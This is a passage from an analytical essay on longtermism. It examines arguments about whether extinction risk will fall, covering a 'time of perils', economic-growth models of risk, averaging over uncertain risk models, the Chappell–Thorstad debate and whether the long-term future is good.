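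Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect such a large fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow up to be more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce risk so much. More patient political institutions are possible, for example, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

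Thorstad's argument about unity is less convincing. If everyone united, a country with 5% of the world's population would have 20 times as many people to care for, and a larger country would see a smaller increase. He infers that reducing existential risk would become at most 20 times as important to such countries, which he considers far too little to bring the risk down from 20% to 0.01%. But that fall is only about eleven halvings. If each halving takes roughly the same effort, as Ord suggested, a twentyfold increase in effort might be enough.

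Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers this outcome unlikely but not extremely so, and many people who expect risk to fall rely on this argument.

Some of Thorstad's readers reply that persistent high risk needs defending too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and it could not have survived 3,000 centuries at a risk near 20% per century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen sharply, and it is not obvious why the rise should be permanent. This seems a fair answer to anyone who treats constant high risk as the default, but it gives less support to the time of perils hypothesis, which requires risk to fall both quickly and far. A return to natural levels would be a large enough fall to matter, since Trammell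 and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century, but history doesn't show how soon that might happen.

### Economic growth as a reason for risk to fall

The most developed argument that extinction risk will fall comes from economics. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the risk might rise and then fall as societies grow richer, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objected that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. He also doubted that spending on safety always makes people safer. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth.

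The revised model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes technology itself dangerous. The risk of catastrophe per year is

δ = kAᵅxᵝ

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, x is the share of this that they do consume, and k is a constant. If x stays the same, better technology always means more danger. To reduce the danger, society must lower x, either by spending on safety or by banning risky technologies. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that people could always reduce risk by holding their consumption steady and devoting all further gains to safety.

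A planner chooses x to best balance consumption and survival. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much to them that the planner accepts the growing danger. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up an increasing share of consumption for safety. The paper's phrase for this is "Safety is a luxury". The result holds at any ordinary discount rate, so it does not require the planner to care much about distant generations.

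Lasting survival is possible only if risk falls fast enough. The chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is e⁻ˣ, where X is cumulative risk, the yearly risk added up over all future time. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually. For example, if the risk per century started at 10% and halved each century, the total would be finite and humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving for good. If it fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/t (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total would grow without limit. A finite total is a stricter condition than a long expected future. In Sittler's step-down example, D is 354 centuries even though extinction is certain eventually.

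In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, cumulative risk is finite only if each successive doubling of consumption benefits people less than the one before. They think the economic evidence supports this condition. In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% per year today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding man-made catastrophe forever. They chose the inputs partly to put the peak where it is, so its timing is not a prediction. In the long run the risk falls by 0.4% of its value each year, and at that pace it would take about 1,300 years to get from its peak to 0.1% per century.

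The model implies that faster technological progress in all areas can make humanity safer by shortening the dangerous period. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year advance raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect on transition risk is less clear, because faster progress also means faster draws from the urn. According to the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

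All of this depends on good policy, chosen by a planner who stands in for a world of rival governments. Thorstad notes that each country would prefer others to pay for safety, since everyone benefits from it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's related objection to the earlier growth model, that states may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite work arguing that present policy is far from optimal. They reply that slowing technology would reduce cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. Competition between states could well be such a failure, because growth doesn't make rivals less afraid of each other.

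## If the path of extinction risk is unknown

Nobody knows whether extinction risk will stay constant, fall or rise, so an estimate of the future's expected value has to average over the possibilities. Sittler discusses this only briefly. He writes that when we are unsure which model is right, we should focus on improving very large futures, other things being equal. If we have enough confidence in models with astronomically large futures, he thinks we should focus only on those futures. This follows because an average depends on the size of each possibility as well as its probability, so a model that is probably false can still account for most of the total.

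### An unknown constant risk

Suppose the risk is the same in every century, but we don't know what it is. We are 99% confident that it is 10%, and give the other 1% to a risk of one in a million. Humanity can expect 9 centuries in the first case and 999,999 in the second, so

D = 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 999,999 ≈ 10,009

Someone who is almost sure that the risk is 10% should therefore put the expected duration at about 10,000 centuries, with 99.9% of that coming from the low-risk model, which they think is wrong. Sittler's advice works well here for lasting improvements in the quality of life. Making every future century 1% better would be worth about 100 centuries like the present one, nearly all of it from the low-risk model.

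Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f centuries at every level of constant risk, so it also adds f centuries on average. Removing that risk entirely adds one century, of which 0.99 comes from the 10% model and 0.01 from the low-risk model.

This assumes that f is the same in both cases, which it may not be. A project that lowered the risk by one in a million would remove all of it in the safe case but only a hundred-thousandth of it in the dangerous one. Nearly all of the gain would come from the safe case, but the total would be only about a hundredth of a century. However f varies, the gain in centuries is the average value of f, which can't be more than one.

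The longer people survive, the more confident they should be that the low-risk model is right. Starting from these credences, they should think the low risk more likely than not after 44 centuries, and be more than 99% sure of it after 100.

Someone with no idea of the risk might instead treat every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving t centuries is then

P(t) = ∫₀¹ (1 − r)ᵗ dr = 1/(t + 1)

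For people who have survived to century n, the estimated risk in that century is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second and 1/100 in the 99th. This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown probability from a run of identical outcomes. The true risk is constant, but the estimate falls because the most dangerous possible worlds tend to end early, leaving the safer ones.

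P(t) shrinks towards zero, so extinction is certain eventually. But D is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. So a person's beliefs can give humanity an even chance of dying out this century and still imply that its expected future is infinite.

Even then, a cut of f in this century's risk adds only f centuries. It raises P(t) by f/(t(t + 1)), and the sum of these increases is

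f × (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …) = f

If the risk really were 1/2 this century, 1/3 in the next, 1/4 in the one after, and so on, P(t) would be exactly the same as before, but removing this century's risk would double every P(t) and add infinitely many centuries. The gain is smaller when the risk is constant but unknown, because a project then mostly prevents extinction in worlds where r is high, and those worlds would probably not last much longer anyway. It is therefore a mistake to average the risk in each century and then calculate a project's value as if those averages were the real path.

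### A small chance that risk will fall

The result changes if some of the uncertainty is about whether risk will fall. Suppose we have 99% credence in a constant risk of 10%, and 1% in a step-down model where the risk is 10% for ten centuries and one in a million from then on. Removing this century's risk adds one century under constant risk and about 38,743 centuries under the step-down model. The average gain is

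0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 38,743 ≈ 388 centuries

The 1% possibility accounts for 99.7% of this. It can account for so much because this century is equally dangerous in both models, so a project is just as likely to save a world with a long future as one without.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued more generally in 2025 that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, even if the other 99% of our credence goes to models in which they are low, unless some opposite possibility cancels them out. He was responding to Thorstad's earlier conclusion that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Even if it is, the hypothesis can still largely determine the average across models.

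Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replied that nobody is entitled to the 1% without an argument. The versions of the hypothesis that give very large values combine several strong claims: that existential risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that the drop will be by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and that risk will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, and says it isn't obvious that it deserves even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. One could make countless strong claims about the distant future, and since rival claims can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities.

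He also points out that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. In one of his examples, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Inventing a kind dictator to balance her would not solve the problem, because it matters how plausible each story is.

In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% only as an illustration for people who already found that figure reasonable. He argued that the paper he had criticised called the case for a time of perils inconclusive, which is not enough to make the expected stakes low. He added that Thorstad's invented dystopias are far less credible than the time of perils.

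Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but Thorstad is right that it requires a specific probability for the step-down model. In the example above, the model contributes more than one century to the gain only if its probability is above about one in 39,000. At 10⁻⁵ it contributes 0.4 of a century, and at 10⁻¹⁵ practically nothing. If Thorstad's four claims were independent and each had a 10% chance of being true, the model would contribute about four centuries. At 1% each, it would contribute less than a thousandth of a century.

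But the claims are not independent. Anything that reduced risk by a factor of 100,000, such as having survived every dangerous technology there is to invent, would probably last, so a very large fall in risk makes lasting safety much more likely. Multiplying four separate small probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance that all four claims are true.

The time of perils is a family of hypotheses that differ in their final risk. A lower final risk makes the project more valuable but may also be less likely. The table keeps the ten centuries at 10% risk and gives 1% credence to a final risk of 0.1%. The last three columns show how many centuries each version adds to the expected gain if credence falls by a factor of 2, 10 or 100 with each step down in final risk.

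| Final risk per century | Centuries gained if true | Credence halves | Credence falls tenfold | Credence falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.01% | 388 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| 0.001% | 3,875 | 9.7 | 0.39 | 0.0039 |
| One in a million | 38,743 | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00039 |

If credence falls less than tenfold at each step, the most extreme versions dominate and Chappell's conclusion follows, but if credence falls faster, those versions hardly matter. Neither philosopher gives evidence about how fast credence should fall, and it is hard to see what would settle the question.

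Thorstad also complains that defenders of longtermism make the same move repeatedly, for example when someone doubts their moral theory or their way of handling tiny probabilities. Each use lowers the expected value. In the step-down example, giving the model 1% credence reduces its contribution from 38,743 centuries to 387. A second 1% factor reduces it to 3.9, and a third to 0.04. An estimate that starts larger remains large after more of these reductions. One blogger whom Thorstad quotes starts from 10⁵² future people, and even a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would leave 10³⁷.

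### Does the total stay finite?

The 2023 Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán covers a wider range of possibilities, combining four paths for extinction risk with five for the value of each year. Risk can be constant, high for one period, high for two periods separated by a safer one, or gradually declining. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or grow exponentially up to a cap.

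Sittler proves that the expected value of the future is finite in these scenarios as long as risk settles at some level above zero. With cubic growth, for instance, value rises by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, while the chance of survival falls by at least some fixed percentage. Each year's contribution therefore eventually shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite.

The results depend heavily on the fixed floor on risk. In Sittler's worked example of a time of perils, the risk after the first century is 0.01% per year, which he says he chose "for no particular reason". At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is less than one in 10⁴³. In the model, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would face the same odds over the next million, even though its survival would be overwhelming evidence that the true risk was lower. Lowering the floor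 to one in a million per century would make reducing risk today nearly 10,000 times as valuable, if the value of each year stayed constant.

Muñoz Morán notes that his proof fails if risk decays all the way to zero. It also doesn't cover uncertainty about the floor on risk. In the example where every constant risk was equally likely, each risk above zero gave a finite expected duration, but the average over all of them was infinite. But a risk that approaches zero doesn't guarantee an infinite expected duration. If the risk were 2/3 this century, then 2/4, 2/5, 2/6 and so on, the expected duration would be exactly one century.

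One scenario can dominate the expected value even if the total is finite. In Muñoz Morán's results, an action that removes one ten-thousandth of extinction risk for five years is worth 0.0005 of a present year if risk and value are constant, and about 55,000 present years if there is a time of perils and value grows cubically. Someone who is nearly certain of the first scenario and gives the second a probability of one in a million would still get about 100 times as much expected value from the second.

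### Uncertainty about the long-run rate

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks how uncertainty affects a philanthropist's choice between spending $1 million on public health, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life, and spending it on reducing existential risk. To be cautious, Tarsney assumes that the second option raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

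How much that is worth depends on the rate of what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, later events that wipe out the difference the money made. Humanity might go extinct anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. Tarsney first treats this rate as constant. Reducing existential risk then beats public health when the rate is below about 0.0135% per year, if humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about one in 80 million per year.

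The second threshold looks very demanding, but Tarsney argues that we shouldn't rely on a single best guess. He gives space settlement a probability of at least one in 1,000. If it happens, he gives a probability of at least one in 1,000 to a rate no higher than one in a million per year. The combined probability of at least one in a million is enough to make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as public health.

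Tarsney observes that here too, an unknown constant rate acts like a falling one. In his model this greatly increases the value of reducing risk, whereas in the constant-risk model above it added nothing. This is because Tarsney fixes the improvement in near-term survival separately from the long-run rate, so a low long-run rate makes the future longer without making the project any less likely to save it. In the constant-risk model, a low r makes the future longer but also makes the project less likely to save it, and the two effects cancel. Whether uncertainty strengthens the case for reducing risk therefore depends on whether today's risk is good evidence of the risk in the distant future.

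Tarsney is uneasy about his own result. On some reasonable views, most of the value of reducing existential risk could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that anyone should act on chances that small. On more optimistic views, the probability might be 10⁻⁸ or higher. One of Tarsney's most favourable assumptions is that future people will use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. He gives this at least one chance in a million if humanity settles space. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of such assumptions might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

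### If the future is bad

All these gains depend on Q(t), the average value of people's lives, being positive. If it is negative for most of the future, longer survival and larger populations generally make things worse.

Averaging over models makes this problem worse, because the unlikely scenario that contributes most of the expected future also largely determines whether that future is good. In the step-down example, 387 of the 388 centuries gained come after the drop in risk. If population stayed constant and lives in that period were on average even 0.3% as bad as present lives are good, removing this century's risk would do more harm than good. Thorstad's example of a torturing dictator is exaggerated, but a long, safe future full of suffering is a serious possibility, and it is the kind of opposite case that Chappell's argument allows for.

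Sittler thinks that the people who control the future will probably have good lives. If their lives became inescapably bad, they could choose to have no descendants, although a survival instinct might stop them. The danger is to beings without this control. If those in charge are altruistic and technologically advanced, they will probably remove most sources of suffering, but they may not care if they are selfish.

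His main evidence is how people treat animals today. About 65 billion chickens were killed for meat in 2016, many of them bred to grow so fast that they developed painful leg disorders. If a selfish future civilisation continued to cause suffering to several times as many animals as there were humans, anyone who gives animals significant moral weight might have to conclude that its survival was bad. Sittler adds that selfishness alone isn't enough to produce suffering on this scale. Factory farming exists partly because it produces meat and eggs cheaply, and nobody knows whether making powerless beings suffer will be economically useful in the distant future.

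One argument for keeping humanity alive without settling the question ourselves is that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide whether to continue, whereas extinction can't be undone. Sittler replies that the beings who suffer are the least likely to have a say. Selfish descendants who benefit from the suffering would have no reason to end it, so we might not want to leave them the choice. If our descendants are altruistic, we already have good reason to want them to survive, whether or not they might someday choose extinction. Leaving them the choice is valuable mainly if they would use it for the sake of others, which is uncertain.

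*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that we may know nothing about whether the distant future will be good. Forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades, and in Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, accuracy declined towards chance within five years. Yet arguments for reducing extinction risk often assume that lives will be good on average for hundreds of millions of years. *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that if we are completely ignorant, we should consider good and bad futures equally likely, which makes the expected value of the long-term future zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives of the people extinction would kill, and reducing the risk would be less cost-effective than some global health charities.

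That conclusion requires good and bad futures to balance almost perfectly. The preprint starts from an estimate that the future is worth 10²⁸ lives if it is good. If a bad future would be equally bad, and the chances were 50.1% good and 49.9% bad, the expected value would still be 2 × 10²⁵ lives. With the chances reversed, it would be −2 × 10²⁵. Sittler's argument gives some reason to expect an imbalance without extrapolating any trend, since people with power usually try to make their own lives good. It provides much less evidence about the lives of everyone else, who might greatly outnumber them.

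Improving the quality of the future avoids much of this difficulty. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's value into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future if we avoid it. The second is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of reaching it. If the expected value of the future is close to zero, the first part is also close to zero, and if it is negative, reducing the risk lowers the action's value, but the second part keeps its value in both cases.

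Sittler likewise suggests promoting concern for powerless beings and better political cooperation, which could raise Q(t) without much effect on survival. He thinks even people who expect a bad future have good reasons not to try to cause extinction, since this would violate many people's strong preferences and bring those attempting it into conflict with everyone trying to prevent it. They would do better to offer a compromise in which they accept humanity's expansion into space and others give more weight to preventing suffering there.
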